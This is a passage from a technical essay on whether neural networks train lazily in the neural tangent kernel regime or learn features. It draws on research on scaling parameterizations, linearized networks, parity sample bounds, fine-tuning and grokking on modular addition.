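The kernel reply applies to practical networks only if they train lazily or nearly so. Even infinite width does not guarantee lazy training, as the comparison of the factors 1/√m and 1/m showed.

### Infinitely wide networks that learn features

Take the earlier network with one hidden layer of m neurons, but leave the power of m open:

f(x) = m^(−a) Σⱼ sⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x)

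Suppose the error is about 1, and each training step should change the output by about 1.

1. The output responds to each neuron's weights with a slope of about m^(−a). The NTK adds up m squared slopes, so it is about m^(1−2a).
2. A step changes the output by about the learning rate times the NTK. The learning rate therefore has to be about m^(2a−1).
3. The same step moves each neuron's weights by the learning rate times the slope, which is m^(a−1).

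The exponent a − 1 separates the two limits. If a is less than 1, each neuron moves less and less as the network widens, and training becomes lazy. If a = 1, each neuron moves by about the same amount at every width. (If a is more than 1, the movements grow without limit.) For a network with 10,000 hidden neurons, the orders of magnitude are:

| | a = 1/2 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | 1 | 0.01 |
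| Learning rate | 1 | 10,000 |
| Movement of each neuron per step | 0.01 | 1 |
| Limit of infinite width | Lazy | Learns features |

Simon and colleagues trace the second scaling to work from around 2018 on mean-field limits, which describe the neurons of a one-hidden-layer network as a population. Later researchers extended the scaling to networks of any depth. The best-known version is Greg Yang and Edward Hu's maximal update parameterization (2021), or μP, a set of rules for how starting weights and learning rates should change with width.

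Simon and colleagues tracked individual neurons in a teacher-student experiment like the earlier one. With a large output scale, the student's neurons hardly moved, even though the loss fell. With a small output scale, the student's neurons grew and lined up with the teacher's three neurons.

Increasing depth can also make a network lazy. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to a running total, and designers shrink these contributions so that the total stays finite. *MuCon* (2026) analyzes a network of L blocks, each with two weight matrices and a scaling factor of L^(−b). When training changes both matrices, the block's output changes by a part that is linear in the weight changes and a part that comes from their product. The second part is L^(b−1) times the size of the first. With b = 1/2 and 100 blocks, this ratio is 0.1, and it approaches zero as the network deepens,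 so each block becomes effectively linear in its weights. With b = 1, the two parts stay comparable. The designers of CompleteP, a scaling recipe, chose b = 1 to avoid this laziness.

### Networks against their linearized versions

An experimenter can test for laziness by training a network alongside its linearized version, which has the same architecture and starting weights but a fixed kernel. If the network is lazy, the two should make nearly the same predictions.

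In an early test of this kind, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, trained a 20-layer image classifier on two standard sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. After some normal training, they replaced the network with its linear approximation at that point and trained the approximation instead. Linearizing after three or four epochs (passes through the training data) gave at most a third of the error of linearizing at the start. Linearizing after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs gave about the same error as normal training throughout.

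Large training steps explained only part of the networks' advantage over linearized ones. Fort and colleagues also continued some runs with a very low learning rate instead of linearizing them, and in the first few epochs these networks still did better than the linearized ones. But *Is deeper better?* (2020) reports experiments in which a low enough learning rate brought a network's test error close to that of the NTK. At ordinary learning rates, networks learned some tasks on which the NTK failed almost completely.

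*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) measured how quickly the error falls as the training set grows. The main task was telling dogs from horses in computer-generated photographs. The paper compared a convolutional network with its own NTK before training and with the NTK of an infinitely wide version. For all three, the error was roughly proportional to n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples.

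| Predictor | β | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network, trained normally | 0.307 | 10-fold |
| NTK of the infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 26-fold |
| NTK of the actual network before training | 0.185 | 42-fold |

The design favoured the kernel account, since the networks used the scaling that makes infinitely wide networks lazy. *Infinite Width Models That Work* attributes part of the usual gap to the simple optimizer assumed in the standard theory, but a difference in optimizers cannot explain the gap here, because all three predictors used stochastic gradient descent with momentum.

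The networks' exponent stayed above the kernel's 0.213 when the width or learning rate changed. It was about 0.28 at both a quarter of the width and 16 times the width. Tripling the learning rate raised it to 0.333, and cutting the rate to a tenth lowered it to 0.262.

With 4,000 training images, widening the network first lowered its error, then raised it towards that of the infinite-width NTK. The network therefore approached lazy behaviour, but only at widths where this made it worse. Vyas and colleagues point out that the equivalence with kernels applies when the width greatly exceeds the number of training examples, whereas in practice the reverse is nearly always true.

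These experiments used small image classifiers, but more recent work extends the doubt to the components of language models. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) argues this about a simplified form of attention. It also cites a 2023 result by Wenger and colleagues that NTK theory applies only to networks orders of magnitude wider than they are deep, a condition practical architectures don't meet.

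### Why linearizing later works

Fort and colleagues found that late linearization closes the gap, even though a linearized network has a fixed kernel whenever the linearization happens. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, explain this result by how the kernel changes during training. It aligns with the function that the network is learning, so inputs with the same label become more similar. That function then has a smaller kernel norm, so a smaller movement of the weights can produce it, and the linear approximation is more accurate over a smaller movement.

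Vyas and colleagues tested how much of the network's performance the changed kernel accounts for. They took the NTK of a fully trained network, discarded the network's own output, and fitted a new kernel predictor to the same training examples. This predictor matched the network's accuracy. At least for these image tasks, normal training can therefore be split into learning a kernel and then fitting a kernel predictor with it.

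But kernels learned from smaller datasets and then frozen did not keep up with the network as the training set grew. Vyas and colleagues froze kernels learned from 16,000 and 64,000 images and fitted them to training sets of different sizes. The kernels' errors fell with training set size with exponents of about 0.10, compared with 0.307 for the network. The kernel learned from 64,000 images was more accurate than the one learned from 16,000, so more data still improved the kernel itself.

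The two groups disagree about when this learning happens. Fort and colleagues describe a few chaotic epochs at the start of training, when the kernel changes rapidly, followed by slow change at a constant speed. If two copies of a network split during the chaotic period and see the data in different random orders, they end up in separate low-loss regions, whereas copies that split later end up in the same one. Vyas and colleagues plotted error and time on logarithmic scales and saw no slowdown. Their network behaved like its initial NTK for about half an epoch, then its kernel improved steadily. Other networks may stay lazy for much longer, which is one proposed explanation for grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training examples.

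Late linearization partly supports the kernel view, because a kernel predictor can replace the last part of training. But it is little evidence about whether networks learn algorithms, because the learned kernel could contain an algorithm, as in the earlier example of a network that computes parity step by step.

### Tasks on which a fixed kernel does better

Changing the kernel does not always help. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues relabelled the CIFAR-10 photographs according to patterns taken from a network's initial NTK, which gave the fixed kernel an advantage. On one of these tasks, an 18-layer network reached 64.7% test accuracy and its linearized version reached 92.8%. A linearized model that used the trained network's kernel reached only 57.8%. The network fitted the training labels much faster than the initial kernel could, but its kernel overfitted them.

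The same patterns were hard for both the network and the fixed kernel, even where their accuracies differed greatly. An NTK can therefore help predict which tasks will be difficult for a network without predicting how well the network will do.

On more natural labels, which separated five kinds of object from five others, some networks did much better than their linearized versions, mostly with larger training sets. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that a network can fit a small dataset while staying close to its starting weights, where the linear approximation is good, but has to move further to fit a larger one. This weakens the case for applying the kernel reply to models trained on enormous datasets.

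The results on the relabelled photographs are also evidence against a simple version of the compression argument. If leaving the lazy regime always led to the rule behind the data, the network would not have performed worse than its own initial kernel. Feature learning has its own biases, which suit only some tasks.

### A proved gap in the number of examples

When feature learning suits the task, it can need far fewer examples than any fixed kernel. This can be proved for parities of two or three hidden bits.

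Let each input be 100 random bits, written as +1 or −1. The target is the product of two of these bits, but the learner is not told which two. There are 4,950 possible pairs. To keep the proof short, we give the network all 4,950 products as inputs, so it only has to find the coefficient for each.

The network is a diagonal linear network, which builds each coefficient from products of weights, much like the earlier network with two weights. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) uses such networks because their starting weights control how they learn. Lazy training finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Feature learning, in the limit of very small starting weights, finds the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values.

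The second preference identifies the right pair quickly:

1. The correct rule has a coefficient of 1 on the right product and 0 on the others, so its sum is 1.
2. Every product is +1 or −1. Coefficients with a sum below 1 can never add up to an answer of +1 or −1, so no exact fit has a smaller sum.
3. Another fit can tie with the correct rule only if some wrong product equals the answer on every training example, or equals its opposite on every one. For a given wrong product and m random examples, the probability of this is 2^(1−m).

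With 20 examples, the probability that any of the 4,949 wrong products fits them all is less than 1%. The network then finds the right pair.

Hsu's argument about parities gives a lower bound for fixed kernels. With m examples, a predictor can capture on average at most a fraction m/4,950 of these functions, which is 0.4% for 20 examples. The bound also applies to the same diagonal network when it trains lazily, so the difference comes entirely from its starting weights.

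| Hidden bits, out of 100 | Possible parities | Examples a fixed kernel needs to halve the average error | Examples that identify the rule with 99% probability under feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | At least 2,475 | 20 |
| 3 | 161,700 | At least 80,850 | 25 |

When the target depends on k hidden bits out of n, with k fixed, learning it with the kernel takes a number of training examples that grows in proportion to nᵏ, whereas a number that grows only in proportion to k log n suffices for feature learning.

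In this example, feature learning also produces the shorter description. Naming one product out of 4,950 takes about 12 bits, while the lazy fit generally spreads its answer over thousands of coefficients. But the description is short only because the network was given the products. An ordinary network has to construct them, which is harder, and it fails to learn parities of many bits. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that fully nonlinear networks also need fewer examples than kernels on some tasks where the answer has a structure the network can discover.

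### Transfer from one task to another

Developers routinely pretrain a network on one task and then fine-tune it on another for which they have little data. The success of this method is hard to explain if the kernel is frozen, because the network would then learn the second task with the same kernel it had before training on the first.

The formula for a lazily trained network shows what can carry over. Let A be the function that the network computes after the first task, and B the correct function for the second. For any function g, define

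R(g) = g(x) − K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹g(X)

where X is the set of training inputs for the second task. R(g) is the part of g(x) that the kernel cannot predict from the values of g at those inputs. Without pretraining, and with an initial output of zero, the error on a new input x is R(B). With pretraining, it is R(B) − R(A).

If tasks A and B are identical, the error disappears. If B is the exact opposite of A, pretraining doubles the error. If they are unrelated, R(A) adds noise.

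Suppose the first task is to answer +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second reverses the signs. A network that has learned to detect cats only needs to reverse its last step, and one example might be enough. A lazy network starts the second task with confident wrong answers and has to correct them based on how similar each input is to the new examples, just as if it had never learned what a cat looks like. The same problem arises whenever two tasks depend on the same features but use them differently.

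A lazy network can transfer its old answers to a sufficiently similar task, and the better starting point may also speed up training. The argument's proponents therefore have to give up the claim that lazy networks cannot transfer anything. But a lazy network cannot transfer a better measure of similarity, so the main argument still holds if practical transfer depends on shared features. It would fail if most successful transfer turned out to be between tasks that call for nearly the same answers.

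Yang and Hu tested more directly whether what a network had learned was useful. They trained word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, and used them to solve word analogies (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025, *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*). The embeddings from an infinitely wide lazy network scored close to zero, and those from a μP network did significantly better.

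### Small changes added over many neurons

St-Arnaud and colleagues dispute the conclusion that lazy networks learn no features. They object that the word-analogy test used a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, in which different words begin with unrelated random embeddings. With two hidden layers and ReLU, even the untrained network gives different words correlated representations. They also argue that changes too small to matter in any one neuron can matter when thousands of neurons change together.

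One study trained ReLU networks on text and measured how far the last hidden layer moved during training. It moved an average distance of 4.9 with 10,000 neurons per layer and 10.6 with 30,000. The study also proved that the dot product of two inputs' hidden representations almost certainly changes during training, even at infinite width.

The proof is compatible with a frozen kernel. If each of m neurons has an activation of about 1, the dot product starts at about m. Lazy training changes each activation by about 1/√m, which changes the dot product by about 1 in total, or one part in 10,000 for 10,000 neurons. The last layer's contribution to the NTK is the dot product divided by m, so that contribution barely changes.

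The measurements are harder to interpret because they give the distance moved without comparing it to the layer's initial size. The largest change in any single neuron also rose from 0.096 to 0.138 as the network widened, whereas lazy theory predicts it should shrink. These networks may not have been very lazy. Still, St-Arnaud and colleagues are right that a fixed kernel can be informative. An untrained deep network already has a useful measure of similarity for many tasks, and lazy training can exploit it.

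### Lazy fine-tuning of pretrained models

Fine-tuning is the strongest remaining case for the kernel view. Malladi and colleagues (2023) used the NTK to analyse how language models change during fine-tuning, and Simon and colleagues cite this among recent evidence that fine-tuning is nearly linear. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' explanation of late linearization applies here too. If pretraining has aligned the kernel with functions like the new target, the weights need to move only slightly to fit that target.

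*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, in earlier kernel results, fine-tuning is lazy (behaves linearly) in some cases and not in others. It proposes enforcing linear behaviour by penalizing the model for moving away from its pretrained version.

Anguita and colleagues give an exact account of fine-tuning in diagonal linear networks. Fine-tuning can be lazy or can learn features, and in each case it may or may not depend on what the network learned in pretraining. Their formula assigns a penalty to each feature, and fine-tuning finds the exact fit with the lowest total penalty. Suppose the network started pretraining with small weights (a scale of 0.01, balanced between the layers), and fine-tuning starts with the output weights at zero. The penalty for a coefficient of 1 is then 0.23 on a feature to which pretraining also gave a coefficient of 1,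 but 1.81 on a feature that pretraining did not use. Fine-tuning can still take up new features, but it favors those that pretraining used. If the output weights start fine-tuning at a large value instead, all features have about the same penalty, and fine-tuning becomes lazy and does not depend on what the network learned in pretraining.

In tests on image classifiers and small transformers, Anguita and colleagues found that the same starting conditions affected how well fine-tuned networks generalized. Developers can therefore influence how lazy fine-tuning is, and lazier fine-tuning does not always generalize worse.

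Lazy fine-tuning does not show that the kernel reply holds for whole models, because the fine-tuning kernel comes from pretraining and includes any algorithm that pretraining built. For example, a small adjustment to the penalties in the earlier coin-counting program changes which coins it selects but leaves its search in place. Nearly linear fine-tuning is unlikely to build a new search, but it could redirect an existing one.

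### Theory in 2026

Theorists still use the lazy regime because they can solve it. Yang (2025), in *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law*, assumes nearly lazy training to derive how a transformer's error falls with training computation C. The avoidable part of the error falls exponentially at first and then in proportion to C^(−1/7), a rate at which halving it takes 128 times the computation. Yang acknowledges that the assumption excludes feature learning and calls the result a baseline that a theory with feature learning should improve on. Because the derivation assumes nearly lazy training, it is not evidence that large transformers are lazy.

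Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, report that the newest theoretical work has moved from lazy training to feature learning. They describe the transition between the two regimes as a crossover, and say that whether it has a sharp boundary depends on the model. The question of whether a network is lazy may therefore have no yes-or-no answer. A network can be nearly lazy for its first half-epoch, learn features for most of training, and become nearly lazy again during fine-tuning.

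Simon and colleagues go further and suggest that the NTK limit is not the right infinite-width limit to study. They say that linearized networks explain several real phenomena, including why models tend to learn simple functions, but lack the strong feature learning of ordinary networks and so lead to overestimates of how much data a task requires. They write that many theorists believe practical networks roughly approximate infinitely large ones and that finite size usually makes performance worse. But the networks that Vyas and colleagues widened performed worse as they approached the lazy limit. This result is easier to reconcile with that belief if practical networks approximate a limit in which networks learn features.

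Theorists have not replaced the kernel formula with an equally general one. Simon and colleagues describe a collection of solvable models that each capture one aspect of nonlinear learning, with no unified framework to connect them. Theorists agree that feature learning requires hidden activations to change during training, but they dispute the rest of its definition. The main premise of the kernel reply no longer holds for networks trained from scratch on large datasets, but no one has yet proved that these networks learn short programs instead.

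## Modular addition as a test of kernel and algorithm

A network that leaves the lazy regime has changed its internal features, but it has not necessarily learned an algorithm. It may only have learned which inputs matter, like the earlier network that nearly copied the first of its two numbers. Modular addition is a good task for distinguishing these two kinds of learning because theorists have proved what a fixed kernel can do on it, and researchers have worked out in detail what a trained network does.

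Modular addition works like a clock. With modulus 113, counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The learner gets the answers for some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers and has to predict the rest. Each number is entered as a row of 113 digits, with a single 1 and the rest 0, so nothing in the input indicates that these are numbers, and 5 is no more like 6 than it is like 90.

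### The delayed jump in accuracy

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on several tasks of this kind. Test accuracy often rose sharply long after the networks had fitted all their training examples, a pattern the researchers called grokking.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830. Training used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The network had memorized its training pairs after about 1,400 epochs but still got most other pairs wrong. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

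### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds by rotating around a circle:

1. For a frequency k, the network places each number a at the angle 2πka/113 and represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle.
2. It adds the angles A and B of the two numbers by multiplying and combining these values: cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
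3. It scores every candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 when c is correct.
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

For 100 + 50 with k = 1, each unit is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees, so 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. Their cosines are 0.750 and −0.935, and their sines are −0.662 and 0.354. The first identity gives 0.750 × (−0.935) − (−0.662) × 0.354 = −0.47, and the second gives 0.88. These are the cosine and sine of 117.9 degrees, the angle for 37. The network doesn't have to subtract 113, because a full turn leaves the cosine and sine unchanged.

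One frequency is not enough in practice. With k = 1, the wrong answers 36 and 38 score 0.998, almost as much as 37. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which disagree about wrong answers:

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
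| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

If all five count equally, the closest wrong answers are 53 and 21, with 2.6 each.

This is a learned algorithm, and it works on pairs the network has never seen. It scores 113 candidates and picks the best, as any classifier does with a fixed list of labels. This isn't evidence of search, because the main computation is finished before the scoring starts.

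### Evidence from altering the network

The description makes predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes the network. Nanda and colleagues replaced or deleted parts of it and measured the loss:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas in sines and cosines of a single frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Delete everything in the output scores except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
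| Delete the sines and cosines of the five frequencies from what the output layer reads | 5.27 |

Without its five frequencies, the network did worse than guessing uniformly among the 113 answers, which gives a loss of 4.73. Deleting everything else improved its performance. Four more networks, trained from other random starts, used three or four frequencies each, and the corresponding deletions had the same effects.

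Nanda and colleagues also traced how the algorithm developed during training. Between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the network relied increasingly on the five frequencies, even for its training pairs, while its test loss stayed flat. Test accuracy alone would not have revealed this change, because it jumped only afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorized.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports a similar mechanism, with periodic features and the same trigonometric identities, in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. But a change in training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism, according to earlier work cited in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

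### Why a fixed kernel fails

Before training, the kernel of a wide, fully connected network depends only on whether two pairs share their first number, their second number, both or neither. The training pairs most similar to (100, 50) are therefore those that start with 100 or end with 50. As with parity, none of these nearest neighbours has the right answer (37 here), because changing only one number always changes the sum.

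Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, proved that this kind of kernel cannot do well in squared error unless it sees a constant fraction of all pairs, however large the modulus. Their argument uses the symmetry of the switches:

1. Scramble the addition table by relabelling the first numbers, the second numbers and the answers, each with its own secret code. Random starting weights treat all the switches alike, so the learner's expected error is the same on the scrambled table as on the original.
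2. A kernel method that could learn addition could therefore learn every scrambled table equally well.
3. But its predictions are combinations of similarity functions that are fixed before it sees any answers. As in Hsu's argument about parities, a limited number of such functions cannot come close to so many different tables.

For modulus 113, if we set aside the average score, which is the same for every table, the scrambled tables spread evenly over a space of 112³ = 1,404,928 dimensions. Each training pair adds at most 113 dimensions to the predictor, one per candidate answer. With 3,830 pairs, the predictor can capture on average at most 3,830 × 113/1,404,928, or 31%, of what distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

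That is only slightly more than the 30% of the table it has already seen. If it fits its training pairs exactly, its squared error on the remaining pairs is on average at least 98.8% of the error from giving every candidate the same score. Halving the error over the whole table takes at least 6,217 pairs, or 49% of the table.

Networks that learn features can learn from a fraction of the pairs that shrinks as the modulus p grows. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, on the order of p^(5/3) pairs are enough for a two-layer network that separates right answers from wrong ones by a wide margin relative to its largest weight. They showed that such a network exists by building one from sines and cosines, and in their experiments gradient descent with a tiny penalty on the largest weight found suitable networks. Leaving out the constants, p^(5/3) is 21% of all pairs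 for a modulus of 113 and 10% for 1,009, while the fixed kernel needs about half in both cases.

The lower bound is on squared error. A predictor can have a large squared error and still rank the right answer first every time, and Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether a similar bound holds for accuracy. Their theorem also does not cover kernels chosen after seeing the answers.

### Grokking as a late departure from lazy training

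These results suggest that grokking occurs because the network first fits its training pairs lazily, with a kernel that cannot generalize, and learns useful features only later. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposed this account. In it, grokking requires an initial kernel that suits the task badly, a lazy start, and an intermediate amount of data. With too little data the network never generalizes, and with plenty it generalizes without delay.

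In their main example, the network has to compute half the square of one hidden weighted sum of the inputs, rather than modular addition. With D inputs, a fixed kernel needs on the order of D² examples, while a network that learns features can succeed with on the order of D. After fitting its training examples, the network slowly aligns its neurons with the hidden sum, and the test error falls. What it learns is hardly an algorithm, so grokking alone is not evidence of one. For modular addition, that evidence has to come from examining the network.

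Mohamadi and colleagues found the predicted pattern in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with plain gradient descent. Its NTK hardly changed until the network had fitted its training pairs, and then changed drastically. In two-layer networks, starting with smaller weights removed the delay in generalisation but slowed training. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) mathematically analyses the same two phases, in which the network quickly approaches the lazy solution and then slowly drifts towards one with learned features.

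The evidence is weaker for transformers trained in the more usual way. Kumar and colleagues eliminated grokking in the transformer from Nanda's study by shrinking the scale α of its output, which should make training less lazy. They also divided the learning rate by α², which keeps the training steps comparable under squared loss and plain gradient descent. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) points out that this does not work with AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay that Nanda's group used. AdamW already compensates for the size of the gradient, so halving α quadruples both the learning rate and the weight decay per step.

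When Singh and colleagues held the learning rate fixed, the trend reversed, and networks with a larger output scale generalized sooner. The features also changed throughout training, which is hard to reconcile with a long lazy phase. The placement of layer normalization, which rescales a layer's inputs to a standard size, strongly affected the delay. Normalizing the inputs to the network's block of neurons worked best, apparently because it stopped the network from using the size of those inputs as a shortcut for memorizing. All the variants Singh and colleagues compared in this test ended up with periodic structure.

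Kumar and colleagues had also seen that this transformer departs from its linear approximation early, and they called leaving lazy training sufficient but not necessary for grokking. That seems right, because their account explains the delay under plain gradient descent, but other things can also cause a delay.

### A kernel machine that learns its similarity

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, a group that includes Belkin, made kernel machines grok modular arithmetic. Their method, the recursive feature machine, puts an adjustable matrix M inside the kernel. In the Gaussian version,

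K(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)/2.5)

M determines which differences between two inputs count, and how much. The method then repeats a short cycle:

1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix, which gives an ordinary Gaussian kernel.
2. Fit the training examples exactly with the usual formula, a = K⁻¹y.
3. At each training example, calculate how fast each output of the predictor changes as each input number changes. Put these slopes in a table J, with a row for each input number and a column for each output.
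4. Average the product JJᵀ over the training examples. The result, G, is the average gradient outer product. Its entry for inputs i and j is large when the outputs respond to both in the same way.
5. Replace M with the square root of G and return to step 2.

The slopes here are with respect to the inputs, whereas the NTK's are with respect to the weights. No step uses gradient descent, and the predictor fits its training data exactly in every round.

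Mallinar and colleagues ran the method for 30 rounds on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. For about the first eight rounds, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss did not change. Accuracy then jumped to 100%. In a separate test modulo 97, the method began to succeed when trained on about 25% of the pairs, whereas, by the count above, a fixed kernel needs at least 48% to halve its squared error. This does not contradict the theorem of Mohamadi and colleagues, because the method's kernel depends on the training answers.

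M changed steadily even while accuracy was flat. With modulus 61, M has 122 rows and columns, one for each switch, and one of its blocks links first numbers to second numbers. By the end, this block was circulant, meaning that its entries were constant along diagonals that wrap around at the edges. Its entry for a first number i and a second number j can be written h(i − j), with the difference taken modulo 61.

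A circulant block makes pairs with the same sum similar. Consider the other kernel that Mallinar and colleagues used, (xᵀMx′)². For the pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′), the linking blocks contribute

h(a − b′) + h(a′ − b)

before squaring. If the two pairs have the same sum, a − b′ equals a′ − b, so the two terms are identical and reinforce each other. With modulus 113, comparing (100, 50) with (90, 60) gives h(40) twice, while comparing it with (90, 61) gives h(39) + h(40). If the values of h are random with an average of zero, the square is on average twice as large for pairs with the same sum. About 34 of Nanda's 3,830 training pairs would have the sum 37, and a kernel of this kind gives them extra influence on the prediction for 100 + 50.

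Mallinar and colleagues tested whether this structure was enough for generalization. They transformed the inputs with a random circulant block and trained an ordinary Gaussian kernel machine on them. The machine generalized, and did better than the machines that had to learn the block.

For multiplication, M at first looked patternless. The stripes appeared only when the numbers were reordered as successive powers of 2, which turns multiplication into addition of exponents. An observer who didn't know this could easily have concluded that the machine had memorized.

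Neural networks trained on the same tasks also learned block-circulant features. Circulant matrices are directly linked to the trigonometric algorithm because they act on each wave of sines and cosines separately. Mallinar and colleagues proved that, with suitable circulant matrices and all the pairs as training data, a kernel machine computes exactly the same function as the trigonometric algorithm, even for inputs that are not rows of switches. The proof uses a separate, hand-chosen matrix for each answer, so it does not show that the learned machines do exactly this.

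### Fixed and learned features

A recursive feature machine predicts as the kernel reply describes, by comparing each new input with its training examples, yet it answers correctly for every unseen pair of numbers. Comparing inputs with stored examples can therefore implement a general rule, provided the learner has found the right measure of similarity.

Lazy networks and ordinary kernel machines fail at modular addition for the same reason, while networks and kernel machines that learn features succeed. Whether a model learns its features therefore matters more than whether it is a network or a kernel machine.

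Mallinar and colleagues conclude that a move from lazy training to feature learning cannot be a general explanation of grokking, because their recursive feature machines improve their features from the first round. The two accounts are closer than this suggests, since a recursive feature machine also begins with a fixed kernel that fits the training data but does poorly on the test data, and it generalizes once the kernel has changed enough. Unlike a network that starts in lazy training, it has no long initial period in which the kernel barely changes. In their neural networks, too, most measures of feature quality began to improve early.

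### What one task says about compression

Modular addition seems to be an excellent example for the compression argument. Storing 3,830 answers takes about 26,000 bits, but the rule fits in a dozen characters of code, and the network has learned a rule by the end of training. It is also the kind of case that Furman's program-synthesis hypothesis requires.

But the network learned a trigonometric procedure with an arbitrary choice of frequencies, spread over hundreds of neurons, rather than the dozen-character Python program. This procedure may well be simple to express in a transformer, whose layers are good at adding and multiplying waves. If so, the relevant measure of length depends on the architecture, and the length of a Python program is a poor guide to what training will find.

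Recursive feature machines are a harder problem for the compression argument. They learn the general rule for modular addition even though their objective has no term for program length and they store every training example. Good generalization is therefore not enough to show that a learner has been compressing.

Weight decay is the obvious source of pressure towards the rule in ordinary networks. Nanda's networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization, and weaker decay lengthened the delay before grokking. The finished circuit handles all pairs with the same weights, and Nanda and colleagues argue that it needs smaller weights than memorization does, so decay favours it. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also divides what the network learns into memorizing and generalizing circuits. According to Kumar and colleagues, its central claim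 is that the generalizing circuit achieves the same loss with smaller weights.

Kumar and colleagues report that a two-layer network trained with plain gradient descent and no weight decay grokked addition modulo 23 while its weights grew. This rules out shrinking weights as a general explanation of grokking. But the network was trained on 90% of the pairs, enough that the counting argument against fixed kernels no longer excludes anything, so the problem was much easier than learning from 30%. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of weight size as still unclear.

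Even where weight decay explains which solution the network learns, it penalizes the sum of the squared weights, and as Vendrov objected, that is a norm, not a description length. On this task, a preference for a small norm and a preference for a short description happen to favour the same solution.

Another experiment suggests that smoothness may also be a source of the pressure. Mallinar and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 40% of the pairs for modulus 61. Without regularization, the networks generalized poorly. They grokked with a little weight decay, and also when the weight decay was replaced by a penalty on the trace of G, which penalizes roughness because it is the average squared slope of the outputs with respect to the inputs. In a network that can change its features, a preference for smooth functions can evidently help to produce an algorithm.

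These results come from a task with no noise, a single exact rule and a few thousand examples, repeated thousands of times in training. Nanda and colleagues caution that larger models use many more circuits on much harder problems, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work even for a one-layer model.

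## What trained transformers compute inside

Nanda's group found an algorithm in a small network by describing its internal quantities, altering them and checking how the output changed. Other researchers have since studied the internals of transformers that solve regression problems, language models that add, and networks that play games. Their findings bear on the claims that a network has learned features, that it has learned an algorithm, and that it has learned to search. These claims are easy to confuse, but a network with excellent features may do no more with them than a kernel predictor would, and most algorithms involve no search.

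### Attention as an average weighted by similarity

A transformer divides its input into tokens, which can be pieces of words, numbers or the squares of a chessboard, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In an attention step, a token collects information from the others. The network computes a query q for the collecting token, and a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ for every token it can see. The step returns

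output = Σᵢ s(q, kᵢ)vᵢ / Σᵢ s(q, kᵢ), where s(q, kᵢ) = exp(q · kᵢ/√d)

and d is the length of a key. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, recognized this as a kernel smoother, an old statistical method that predicts the average of the known answers, weighted by similarity. Strictly, s is not a kernel. The network computes queries and keys with different weights, so the similarity of A to B can differ from that of B to A. In their experiments a symmetric version worked about as well.

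A smoother is cruder than the kernel predictors of the earlier sections because it averages the known answers directly, without solving any equations. With the same Gaussian kernel and the same two training points (inputs 0 and 1, answers 0 and 1), the smoother returns 0.38 at 0 and 0.62 at 1, so it does not reproduce even the training answers. At 10 it returns almost exactly 1, because the point at 1 is far more similar to 10 than the point at 0 is. An average always stays within the range of the values being averaged, so one attention step cannot continue a rising line.

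None of this directly supports the kernel reply, which is about comparing a new input with the training examples. Attention compares tokens within the current input, using a similarity measure learned in training.

### Regression inside a forward pass

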